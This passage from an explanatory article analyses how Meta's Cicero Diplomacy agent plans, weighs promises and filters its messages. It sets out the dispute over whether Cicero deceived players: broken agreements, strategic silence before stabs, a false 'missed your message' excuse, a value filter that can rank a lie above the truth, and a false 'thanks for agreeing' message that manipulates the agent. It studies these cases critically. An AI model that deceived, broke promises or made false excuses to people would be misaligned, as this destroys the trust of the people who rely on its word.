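Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest one when the turn ends. It sent and received 292 messages per game on average, or about 18 per turn in a game that lasted all 16 turns. To let Cicero answer within 15 to 30 seconds in fast games, the researchers ran its conversation with each player on a separate machine. Each machine restarted its computation only when that player wrote, so it could be slightly behind on the other conversations. Cicero also reused a plan for several outgoing messages if nothing new had come in.

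Only the last plan determines the orders. By then, Cicero may have sent messages that fitted an earlier one.

### Allowing for other players' secret deals

The adjustment in step 3 matters most when two other players are working together. In the earlier coordination game, England and France can drive Germany out of Belgium only if one attacks and the other supports. Suppose Cicero plays Germany and predicts separately that England and France are each equally likely to attack or support. If their choices were independent, one would attack and the other support only half the time.

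But England and France can talk, so they will probably match more often than that. Cicero cannot read their messages, but its self-play policy covers the orders of all players jointly and reflects how often such moves fit together. Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and gives each one the weight

w = π(all the orders together) / product of π(each player's orders alone)

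where π is the self-play policy. Say this policy gives 45% to each of the two combinations that work and 5% to each of the two that fail. Each player's orders alone have a probability of 50%, so a working combination gets a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and a failing one gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. After the reweighting, Cicero expects the attack to succeed 90% of the time instead of 50%.

### Why self-play used a joint anchor

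The value function also had to account for private coordination. Simulating conversations throughout self-play would have taken far too much computation, so Bakhtin and colleagues left messages out of the training games. They relied on human orders, which already reflect the effects of talking. A model that jointly predicts all seven players' orders will learn that French support for an English attack tends to come with that attack, even without the message that arranged it.

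In ordinary piKL, each player has a separate anchor, so this link between the players is lost. The researchers therefore developed CoShar piKL (short for "correlated and shared"), in which all players share one anchor over combinations of actions:

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Σᵢ Qᵢ(*a*ᵢ)/λ)

Here *a* is a combination of everyone's actions, τ(*a*) is how often people play that combination, and Qᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the average score of player *i*'s action in it. If people's choices were independent, the formula would be the same as piKL's.

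In the Belgium example, suppose that England and France would each score three points more by attacking than by supporting, and that λ is 0.03, the value used in Cicero's training. With separate anchors, each player attacks 73% of the time, and the joint attack works 39% of the time because they often both attack. With the joint anchor, which initially gives each working combination a 45% probability, the joint attack works 85% of the time. A value function trained on play with separate anchors would therefore assign little value to alliances.

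The full method is impractical, because seven players with 35 actions each have about 64 billion combinations. The researchers replaced it with a shortcut called correlated best response. In each position of a training game, the program does the following:

- It estimates the score of each player's actions by sampling what the others would do alongside them, using the current policy network.
- It samples combinations as if the players chose independently and reweights them with the joint anchor, much as in step 3 of the planning.
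- It moves the policy network a small step towards the result.

Over the whole training run, these small steps replace the many iterations of a search. The anchor stays fixed, as in Diplodocus.

The researchers compared value functions by giving each to an agent that played against two kinds of opponents. The "coordinating" opponents were six imitation agents whose orders came from one joint policy, as if they had talked. The others were a mixed group of agents that planned independently. The standard errors are about one point.

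| Training of the value function | Score against six coordinating agents | Score among independent planners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, separate policies | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, joint policy | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with separate anchors (the Diplodocus method) | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with a joint anchor (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

The joint anchor gained eight points against players who coordinated but lost four against players who didn't, so it was an adaptation to the game with messages rather than a general improvement.

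### What a promise is worth

When Cicero agrees to something, the agreed action becomes more probable under its own anchor, and the term λ ln τ(*a*) then favours that action in the final choice. Cicero keeps the agreement as long as

u(stab) − u(keep) < λ × ln(τ(keep)/τ(stab))

For an invented case, suppose that after the messages, the anchor gives the agreed action a probability of 90% and a stab 1%. The agreed action is 90 times as likely, so the promise is worth

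0.003 × ln 90 = 0.003 × 4.50 = 0.0135

or 1.35 percentage points of expected score. If the stab gains 1.3 points, Cicero keeps its word. If it gains 1.4 points, Cicero stabs. There is no randomness near the threshold, because Cicero always plays the action with the highest total.

At Diplodocus's λ of 0.0001, the same odds would be worth less than a twentieth of a point, so Cicero's final choice follows its anchor much more closely than Diplodocus's does. But the value of a promise grows slowly as the odds rise. If the agreed action were 9,000 times as likely as the stab, instead of 90 times, the promise would be worth only 2.7 points.

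The promise may not account for all of the 1.35 points. If people in this position would have cooperated nine times as often as they stabbed even without talking, the anchor would have favoured cooperation by 0.66 points anyway, and the agreement added the remaining 0.69.

An agreement also changes what Cicero expects from its partner, which can make betrayal more attractive. In the position with Belgium and Brest, counting only the centres at the end of the turn, England's stab (taking Brest) gains 6.25 points if France sends support and nothing if it doesn't. If Cicero, playing England, expects French support 20% of the time, the stab gains 1.25 points on average, which is not enough to outweigh the promise. Once France has agreed to help and Cicero expects support 90% of the time, the average gain rises to 5.6 points.

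Whether Cicero then stabs depends on its value function, which does not take messages as input. A position has the same value whether England took Brest after promising not to or after saying nothing. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considers only how messages affect the current turn's actions, not how they affect longer-term relationships. Cicero will adjust its forecasts when France replies angrily on the next turn, but it cannot anticipate that reply when deciding whether to stab.

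In Cicero's planning, the pull of the anchor is therefore nearly the only thing that penalizes breaking a promise more than an unannounced attack. The candidate list may add some protection, because an agreement can push an unlikely stab off the list of 35, and Cicero cannot play a stab that isn't on it.

If all of Cicero's options have the same expected score, its choice depends only on the anchor. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the research team's account, MetaAI_Official, gave the example of a game that Cicero is certain to lose whatever it does. Cicero will then play as a person might, which can include retaliating against whoever attacked it. Cicero can thus take revenge when doing so doesn't lower its expected score, and the anchor may also lead it to take revenge when the loss in expected score is small.

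### Cicero's forecasts rely more on promises than its own choices do

To predict other players, Cicero uses six equally likely values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. Most are well above the 0.003 it uses for its own orders. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted dialogue to strongly influence what Cicero expects others to do, while leaving Cicero free to deviate when the most human-like action was a poor one.

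The next table applies the piKL formula to another player who has made a promise. The anchor again makes the agreed action 90 times as likely as a stab. The table shows how often Cicero would expect that player to stab, averaged over the six types, and what Cicero itself would do.

| Gain from the stab | Predicted chance that the other player stabs | Cicero in the same situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12% | Keeps its promise |
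| 1 point | 21% | Keeps its promise |
| 3 points | 37% | Stabs |
| 10 points | 54% | Stabs |

Cicero therefore plans for some betrayal even when the other player would gain little from it, because one of the six types is a near-maximizer. When the gain is large, Cicero still assigns a fair chance to the other player keeping the agreement, even though Cicero itself would break it. At a λ of 0.3, a player would have to gain 135 points from a stab to be equally likely to stab or keep the agreement, but a game is worth at most 100 points.

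The real values vary with the position because Cicero multiplies all six by a factor that grows with the uncertainty of the player's score, which it estimates from 100 short simulations. The factor is about 1 when the standard deviation is five points and about 2 when it is ten. The researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when more is at stake. On the first turn, Cicero also multiplies the values by ten to allow for the variety of human openings.

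### Three replies from England

The Cicero paper illustrates the effect of dialogue with a game in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would do better to stop. Cicero has offered to stop so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers tried three replies from England and recorded Cicero's new plan after each.

| England's reply | Cicero's forecast | Cicero's plan |
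|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England withdraws to the North Sea with a probability of 85% | Withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because France has been fighting England all game and might stab again | England attacks with a probability of about 90% | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps the armies on the coast to defend |
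| Agrees to leave the Channel, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both places would make France too vulnerable | Withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast |

After the friendly reply, Cicero cooperates but still allows a 15% chance that England will do something else. The demand about Kiel and Holland presumably made those moves more likely under the anchor, but they would have lowered Cicero's expected score by more than the anchor could offset.

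In the comments on *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a summary posted on the day of the announcement, someone asked whether Cicero learns not to trust dishonest players, and another commenter said yes, citing this example. But Cicero could have rejected England's demand just because it found the moves were bad for France, which it would have found even if England had been sincere. Cicero would have a harder time resisting a liar whose request looked harmless.

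### A false "thanks for agreeing"

Another example compares planning with pure imitation. Cicero plays England, and the imitation network gives a probability of about 94% to convoying an army to Norway, which follows naturally from England's opening. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium and writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but after the message the network gives the convoy to Belgium a probability of 85%.

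Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that people send such messages almost only when there has been an agreement. The network has learned that a message of thanks goes with the move it mentions, but it doesn't distinguish between a message that reports an agreement and one that creates it. In a similar example from Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), a player tells the agent they are glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris. An agent that only imitates might leave Paris even if that is an obvious blunder.

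The paper says that Cicero's planning eliminates this weakness, but the formula suggests that it only greatly reduces it. If the remaining 15% all belongs to Norway, Russia's message makes Belgium 5.7 times as likely as Norway under the anchor, which gives Belgium an advantage of 0.003 × ln 5.7, or about half a point. Cicero will still send its army to Norway if that scores at least half a point more. If the two convoys are closer in value than that, the false message can determine which one Cicero chooses.

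### What simulated games show about talking

To find out which parts of Cicero mattered, the researchers played one agent against six copies of another, with 280 games for each pairing. The six copies were either Cicero or an imitation agent that chose its orders and message topics by copying people. An even share among seven players is 14.3%, and the standard errors are below two points.

| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
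|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function trained without self-play | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | – |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn against taking Cicero's results against imitation agents as evidence that talking is hugely valuable. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents learned this association without its cause, so anyone could win their cooperation by writing often, almost regardless of what the messages said. The false thanks worked for the same reason. Cicero even scored slightly better, at 35.5%, when the researchers stopped tying its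 messages to its plans and switched off the filters that removed bad messages, because more messages then got through. The researchers concluded that games against imitation agents may be an unreliable way to judge changes to an agent's dialogue.

The games against six Ciceros are more informative because those opponents also consider their own interests. Sending four times as many messages gained only 1.4 points in these games, which could be due to chance. An agent that neither sent nor read messages lost nearly four points, so communication helped among planners. The results don't separate the effect of not sending messages from the effect of not reading them.

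*More Victories, Less Cooperation* looked at the same question with 180 games among Ciceros, in which only three of the seven players could send messages. Those three used full English in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the rest. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The interval leaves room for a modest benefit, but Cicero's results against its own copies depend little on what it says.

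### The league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. They were anonymous, and nobody had told them that a program was in the game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The even share of 14.3% is a fairer comparison, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and a higher score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five games, it came second to a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

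These games stopped at the end of 1908, unlike those in the no-press tournament, which had random endings. On the last turn, seizing an extra centre often gains far more than the point or two that an agreement is worth to Cicero.

To see how well Cicero worked with its allies, the researchers counted support orders between players in the league games. They also computed the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages, and the orders Diplodocus-High would have given in the same positions. The table gives averages per game. A support is coordinated if the other player made the supported move, and effective if it changed the outcome.

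| Orders from | Supports for other players | Effective supports | Supports for other players' moves | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after negotiating | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

The effective and coordinated columns include supports that the player received as well as those it gave.

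Diplodocus-High would have offered the most support, but the smallest share of it would have matched what other players did. Negotiation raised Cicero's coordinated supports by a quarter, from 83 to 104 over all 40 games, and closed roughly a third of the gap with human players. The paper gives no standard errors.

The comparison also favours the orders that Cicero actually played. The other players had talked to Cicero during the turn and adapted their moves to what it said, so orders from before the conversation were bound to fit those moves less well. Diplodocus, meanwhile, had no chance to build an understanding with these players through its own signals. The figures therefore show that Cicero changed its orders to fit what it had discussed, but they do not measure how much it would have cooperated in a game without messages.

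### How often people changed Cicero's mind

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured more directly whether people could persuade Cicero to change its planned orders. In 24 games with two to four people each and Cicero in the remaining seats, the human players entered their planned orders before each turn's negotiation, and the researchers recorded Cicero's initial plan. Persuasion counted as successful if someone suggested an order that was not in the recipient's initial plan and the recipient then played it. A program detected these cases in the messages. Of the successes it flagged, 81% were real, and it found 72% of all real successes.

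| Who made the suggestion | To a person | To Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People who tried to change Cicero's orders succeeded about one time in twelve, compared with about one in five when they tried to change each other's. This fits a planner that gives an agreement only a point or two of weight, but other explanations are possible. Cicero may already have planned the sensible moves that people suggested, in which case the suggestion could not count as a success. The players also knew that some of their opponents were programs, and may have made Cicero worse offers than they made each other.

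## 2022–2026: honest messages, changed plans and the dispute over premeditation

Cicero's planner values a promise at only a point or two of expected score, so Cicero sometimes breaks one. A broken promise was dishonest if Cicero was already planning to break it when it sent the message. Its developers said that its messages matched its plans when it sent them, and that it sometimes changed those plans afterwards. Critics argued that in one game it had planned the betrayal before making the promise.

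### Writing messages from a plan

The promises in Cicero's messages come from its planner, not its language model. Before each message, the planner gives the language model an intent, a set of orders for Cicero and the recipient, and the model writes a message to suit those orders. If the intent includes Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the model might write a request for that help.

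Cicero's part of the intent for the current turn is the single action it would play if the turn ended at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design to maximize Cicero's honesty and ability to coordinate, accepting that it might reveal plans the recipient could exploit.

For the recipient's part, Cicero instead considers actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely one, both in its own forecast and in a model of what people would discuss at that point. It then picks the one with the highest expected score for Cicero.

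Suppose Cicero plays England in the position with Belgium and Brest, and plans to take both. It scores 45.3% if the French army supports the attack on Belgium, and 33.3% if that army returns to guard Brest. If both French actions are likely enough, the intent will contain the support order, and Cicero will probably ask France for support. The request matches Cicero's plan, but it also helps keep the French army away from Brest.

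The Cicero paper includes an example with a similar omission. England plans to convoy an army to Norway and to move against Russia in the Barents Sea. The model's message to Germany mentions both moves, but its message to Russia contains only a question about whether Russia minds an English army in Norway.

### How the model learned to match words to orders

To train the language model, the researchers needed human messages paired with the orders each message described. They could not use the orders players submitted, because players lie and change their minds. Instead, they trained a second network, the intent model, to infer the orders from the conversation up to each message. They also added two invented messages in which both players say they have entered their orders, so that the network would treat those orders as agreed.

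The intent model had to learn from human games, so the researchers tried to remove lies from its training data. They gave each turn a lie score, the estimated likelihood that a player would begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method can only find lies that people are likely to complain about.

On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred orders included the ones in the message 97% of the time. The figure was 93% when suspect turns were kept and 77% for the simplest version of the network. These percentages measure how well the labels describe human messages, so they don't show how often Cicero told the truth.

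*AI Deception* cites the "truthful" subset as part of Cicero's own training, but the researchers used that subset to train the intent model. They trained the language model that writes Cicero's messages on the full collection, including the lies. If a person promised to support an attack on Belgium and then attacked Belgium instead, the intent model would usually label the message with the support order, because the message describes that order. The language model would then learn from this lie how to write a promise of support when the plan is to give support.

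The training data contain few messages that match a hostile plan, because people rarely tell a victim about an attack in advance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile intents sometimes fell outside what the model had learned, so the method is likely to be less reliable just before a stab.

Two expert players who worked on the project checked unfiltered messages for 126 positions they had picked as interesting. They judged 117 of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan and nine inconsistent, compared with 105 consistent messages from a similar model that did not receive the plan.

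### One filter for contradictions, another for costly honesty

Cicero generates several candidate messages and filters them. One filter checks for messages that contradict the plan. It uses a network that predicts people's orders from their conversations to compare the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the new message. If the message lowers that probability by more than a set threshold, Cicero discards it.

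The researchers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Only 20 contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of them (65%) and rejected 24% of the other messages. That would leave seven contradictions among about 760 messages, or just under 1%. Cicero sent about 130 messages per league game, so at this rate roughly one message per game would have contradicted its current plan. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 cases from an early version.

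The filter's threshold was 0.005. If this is an absolute difference in probability, as the paper's description suggests, the filter cannot catch a contradiction when the planned action's probability was already below 0.5%. Some stabs could be that unlikely, because the probability applies to a complete set of orders and people seldom attack a player who has just agreed to help them.

Another filter is meant to keep honesty from putting Cicero at a strategic disadvantage, which the researchers compared to not announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates the expected score of its own planned action. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero drops the worst three and chooses at random from the rest. The researchers set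 these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

The next table shows how the two filters would treat four messages from England to France when England plans to take Belgium and Brest. The probabilities of French support are invented, and the scores count only the centres at the end of the turn.

| Message to France | Relation to the plan | Chance that France sends support | England's expected score |
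|---|---|---|---|
| England is going to take Brest too | Reveals it | 5% | 33.9% |
| A friendly remark about the game | Says nothing about it | 50% | 39.3% |
| A request for support into Belgium | Fits it but leaves out Brest | 85% | 43.5% |
| The same request, with a claim that the second fleet is going to Spain | Contradicts it | 90% | 44.1% |

The value filter ranks the lie first and the honest warning last, because it ranks messages only by their effect on England's score. The contradiction filter should remove the lie, but it misses about a third of such messages, and a lie it misses is more likely to reach France than the warning. The request that leaves out Brest passes both filters easily.

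Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how often the value filter favoured a false message. But Cicero's design included no general preference for telling the truth. The system was meant to avoid contradicting its plan, and to avoid revealing the plan when doing so would hurt its position in the game.

### Promises with no plan behind them

The contradiction filter compares a message only with Cicero's current plan. Because Cicero keeps re-planning during the turn, a promise can be accurate when France reads it and out of date a few seconds later. No rule makes Cicero send a correction, and if the new plan is an attack, the value filter tends to discard such a message.

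Promises about later turns have a weaker basis because the planner doesn't choose the orders for those turns. An intent does include future orders, up to the next turn in which units move, but to save time, the researchers had an imitation model predict the ones people would probably discuss. They considered planning these orders less important because the future position was uncertain.

In one test game, Cicero played Austria and suggested that Italy attack Turkey by sea. The Italian player, one of the researchers, was willing but said Italy would need help in 1902. Cicero replied, "Of course, happy to do that!" At best, Cicero based this promise on a prediction of what a person in Austria's position would do.

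A promise of peace for the rest of the game covers more turns than these predicted orders do. Cicero has no plan that long, so it cannot intend either to keep or to break such a promise.

Cicero readily made such promises. To improve its first message of each game, the researchers inserted two sample messages by expert players into the conversation history, and the language model copied their style. In one sample, Austria offers Germany a demilitarized zone, an area both sides agree to keep empty, and says it would be glad to help in any way it can.

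### What Meta said about Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had achieved human-level play by controlling Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". On its website, Meta AI also presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics.

The team defended this description in a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*. The MetaAI_Official account wrote that the agent doesn't always follow through because it may change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, who had joined the project, added that Cicero only "lied" by accident. He said the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

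Goff had an advantage over outside critics because he could see the plans behind the messages, but he didn't say how many cases he had checked. His explanation that Cicero had changed its plans also doesn't cover every false message, since some contradicted the plan Cicero had when it sent them. These may have been accidents, as he said.

Some contradictions were plainly language model errors. In one example from the paper, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army into Venice and later objected to the move. The Italian player, again one of the researchers, pointed out that Cicero had suggested it, and Cicero gained nothing from the exchange.

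According to *AI Deception*, Mike Lewis, another member of the team, made the stronger claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. This is harder to defend, because Cicero chooses its orders by comparing the scores of different actions, including attacks on allies. A stab chosen this way is as intentional as any other move Cicero makes. Lewis's claim could be true only if "intentionally" means that Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise.

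### The alliance against England

Park, Goldstein and colleagues made the case against Meta in *AI Deception*, released in 2023 and revised for the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They searched Cicero's game records and found what they called numerous examples of deception that Meta's paper had not reported. Their main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

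The two versions describe the example differently. In the 2023 version, Cicero agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades there, and reports to Germany that they are ready to attack.

The 2024 version calls the agreement with Germany a "Sealion" alliance against England. In this account, Cicero promises to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium. Once England is convinced, Cicero reports back to Germany. At the end of the turn, Cicero attacks England in Belgium instead of supporting the move.

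The 2024 account is the better evidence because it describes Cicero promising a particular order and submitting a contradictory one on the same turn. Cicero therefore broke an agreement. It is harder to determine whether it was already planning the attack when it promised support.

Park and colleagues say a change of mind cannot explain the example, because Cicero planned with Germany to betray England before it allied with England. In a human player, this sequence would be strong evidence of premeditation, since a person who has just agreed to attack England and then offers it help is probably setting a trap.

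The order of the messages is weaker evidence about Cicero, because an agreement with Germany makes an attack on England more likely in later searches but does not commit Cicero to attacking. At least three sequences of events fit the messages and orders.

In one interpretation, Cicero changed its plan twice. Its conversation with England first made supporting the move to Belgium the best option, so the promise of support was honest when Cicero sent it. England then agreed to leave the North Sea, which made an attack more profitable, and Cicero's next search chose the attack. Under this interpretation, the promise created the opportunity to betray England, but Cicero did not make it for that purpose.

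In another possible sequence, Cicero was already planning to attack, and the language model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan. The contradiction filter missed it, and the value filter may have favoured it because it drew England out of the North Sea. This sequence comes closest to what Park and colleagues describe, since Cicero would have sent a promise it did not plan to keep. But it would not have planned the false promise as a step towards the attack. The planner chooses orders, and the promise would have come from the language model, which was supposed to describe those orders accurately.

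The third possibility is a delay between the separate machines that handled Cicero's conversations. The machine writing to England could have used a plan made before Germany's latest message, so the promise would have matched a plan Cicero had already dropped.

The intent that accompanied the promise would help decide between these explanations. If it contained French support for Belgium, the promise matched the plan given to the language model, and the timing would show whether that plan was still current. If it contained an attack on England, the promise was false from the start. Two changes of plan would be much less likely if Cicero promised to help England and then immediately told Germany it was ready, with no new message in between.

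Game transcripts contain messages and orders but not intents, so they show that Cicero misled England and broke its word, but not that it planned to. Goff's general statement doesn't settle whether it did, because he did not discuss this message.

### The demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia

In the other example from game 438141, Cicero made a longer promise. Still playing France, it agreed with England to set up a demilitarized zone, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.

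*AI Deception* presents this as a betrayal but does not say that Cicero planned it in advance. That is a fair reading, because the agreement came before the proposal. When Cicero agreed, its plan could have included keeping units out of the zone that turn, but not in later years. The proposal to Germany shows that Cicero was ready to abandon the agreement, but only an order that sent a unit into the zone or attacked England would have broken it.

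In a different game, which Meta published as a video, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, but later attacked Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

Here too, the promise covered more turns than Cicero plans ahead. Its orders broke the agreement, but nothing in the example suggests that it was already planning the attack when it agreed, and the evidence fits a later decision to attack.

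Cicero's explanation, which might suggest that it acted out of fear, is weak evidence of why it attacked. The language model does not receive the reasons for the previous turn's orders. It receives the conversation, the board, recent orders and the new intent, and writes what a person might say in that situation. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind complex actions, and they trained a special classifier to catch bad justifications. Cicero's planner does forecast attacks by other players, so a high estimate of the danger from Russia could have contributed to its decision. The planner's forecast of Russia's orders on that turn would be much better evidence than the explanation.

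These examples prove that Cicero broke agreements with people, which Meta had already admitted could happen. They cannot show how often it did so, because Park and colleagues looked for cases of deception instead of drawing a random sample of promises. Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, but one game cannot show how Cicero would have done if it had kept its word.

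Meta did not contest the findings when the journal version appeared. According to a May 2024 AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the company said that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. This response leaves the question of premeditation open.

The two sides were also using different standards. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, and they do not require the system to have beliefs or intentions. Meta's defence was about intention. Cicero could regularly mislead people by making promises and then changing its plans, without ever planning a lie. It would then be deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition, even though Meta would be right that it did not lie intentionally. But "premeditated deception" also implies that Cicero planned to deceive, which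 their definition cannot establish.

### Silence before an unwelcome move

Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, described to Dharna and colleagues another way in which it misled people. He said Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had decided on a move that the player would dislike, whether a stab or just something annoying. It sometimes also failed to reply when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for Cicero.

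According to Zijlstra, Cicero went silent because it generated candidate messages that were honest about its plan, and the filter for strategic value rejected them all. The published description of Cicero doesn't quite support this, because the value filter drops only three of eight candidates. If no message was left, other filters must have rejected some too. In the league, the nonsense filters rejected 53% of the messages they checked, and the contradiction filter rejected 19%.

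The rules for when to write may also have contributed. In the first two years of a game, Cicero tried to write to every player each turn. After that, it made an extra attempt to contact a player if its first plan of the turn had one of them helping the other, or both attacking a common enemy. It made no such attempt to contact a player it planned to attack alone. The effect was probably modest, since these extra attempts accounted for less than about 16% of Cicero's messages after the first two years.

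Whether silence counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* defines deception as saying something to change another's belief, which excludes silence. The 2025 survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* uses a broader definition, which covers systems that induce false beliefs to benefit themselves.

Whether Cicero's silence was deceptive depends more on what it had said earlier than on the wording of the definition. If it had promised nothing, its silence only withheld a plan, as Diplomacy players often do, and the other player could take it as a warning. But if Cicero had promised support earlier in the turn and then decided to attack, its silence left the player relying on a promise Cicero no longer meant to keep. When the value filter caused the silence, it was because the truth would have led the player to respond in a way that hurt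 Cicero. A regular pattern of such silences is deceptive in effect, even if the original promises were honest.

### The missed-message excuse

According to Zijlstra, Cicero often apologized on the next turn, particularly if it still planned to work with the player. It claimed that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating. By then, Cicero was in a much better position than if it had done what they wanted. The excuse worked less well when Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

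Zijlstra thought that Cicero had learned the excuse from human games, where people often write something similar after a silence. This is plausible, because an apology is a likely continuation when the language model's input contains an unanswered message followed by an unwelcome move.

The excuse could occasionally have been true. Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, so a proposal in the last few seconds of a turn could have arrived too late to affect its orders. In the cases Zijlstra described, however, both parts of the excuse were false. Cicero had received and processed the proposal in time and settled on a different plan, and it had not changed its orders because of the proposal.

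None of Cicero's filters was designed to catch this kind of lie. The contradiction filter checks whether a message makes the current turn's planned orders less likely, and an apology for the previous turn usually won't. The nonsense filters screen for mistakes typical of language models, but people write excuses like this too. The value filter would tend to keep the excuse if it made the other player more cooperative.

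The excuse is therefore a clearer case of deception than the silence. It was a false statement about the past that gave the other player a false belief and helped Cicero keep an ally. But it may not have been an intentional lie, because the language model could have written it without any plan to mislead.

Even a definition of deception that doesn't require intention has to include or exclude imitation. The 2023 version of *AI Deception* lists imitating text among the goals that can lead a system to deceive, so it would cover the excuse even if Cicero was only copying people. The 2024 version replaces this item with "other strategic goals". Under that wording, the case for calling the excuse deceptive is stronger if the value filter helped to select it, but Zijlstra's account doesn't show whether it did.

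Dharna and colleagues present the silence and the excuse as strategies that Cicero learned through reinforcement learning, which favours actions with a high expected score. But Cicero's self-play games contained no messages, so it could not have learned there that silence or excuses would improve its score. Although self-play shaped the value function that the value filter uses, Cicero's developers designed the filter, and the wording of the excuse came from human conversations.

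Zijlstra described general habits without saying how many games they came from. The claim about missed messages would be fairly easy to check, because the game records include the time of each player's messages and Cicero's logs could show whether it made a new plan before the turn ended.

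## 2022–2026: experiments that counted broken agreements

Examples from single games show that Cicero broke agreements, but not how often. Two research groups have counted broken agreements in Diplomacy. A group at DeepMind gave its agents formal contracts and recorded every breach. A group led from the University of Maryland compared messages with the orders that followed in games between people and Cicero.

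### Contracts instead of conversation

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let agents communicate only by agreeing to contracts about the coming turn. Each contract states exactly what an agent promised, so a program can check every order against it.

The agents are DeepMind's earlier ones, trained with best response policy iteration. They do not use piKL and have no penalty for departing from human play, so the experiments can't show the effect of such a penalty. But these agents choose orders by looking one turn ahead and scoring the result with a value function, much as Diplodocus and Cicero do, so the results bear on when such a planner gains from betrayal.

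The researchers tested two protocols:

- In Mutual Proposal, the only contract is peace for one turn, and it takes effect if both agents offer it. An agent breaks it by trying to enter a province the other occupies, by entering or staying in the other's supply centre, or by helping another unit do either.
- In Propose-Choose, a contract fixes all of both agents' orders for the turn. Each agent may propose one contract to every other agent and then picks one from those on the table. A deal requires both to pick the same one.

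An agent offers peace if its simulations of the next turn give it a better chance of winning with the contract than without it. For full contracts, it uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the contract with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose England and France each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that gives them 21% and 16% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that gives them 18% each scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agent prefers the even split, which the other side is also more likely to accept.

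When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won more often than agents that couldn't, by a factor of up to 2.49 under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 under Mutual Proposal.

### Betrayal pays until the victims retaliate

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever doing so scores even slightly better. Against agents that always kept their contracts, it won two to three times as often as they did.

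This is roughly how Cicero would behave with a λ of zero, because its anchor would then give a promised action no extra weight.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators make no more contracts with an agent that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and, for the rest of the game, choose the orders that maximize

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is 1. If an attack would cost the Sanctioning Agent two points and the deviator ten, it attacks. Diplodocus rarely predicts revenge at that price.

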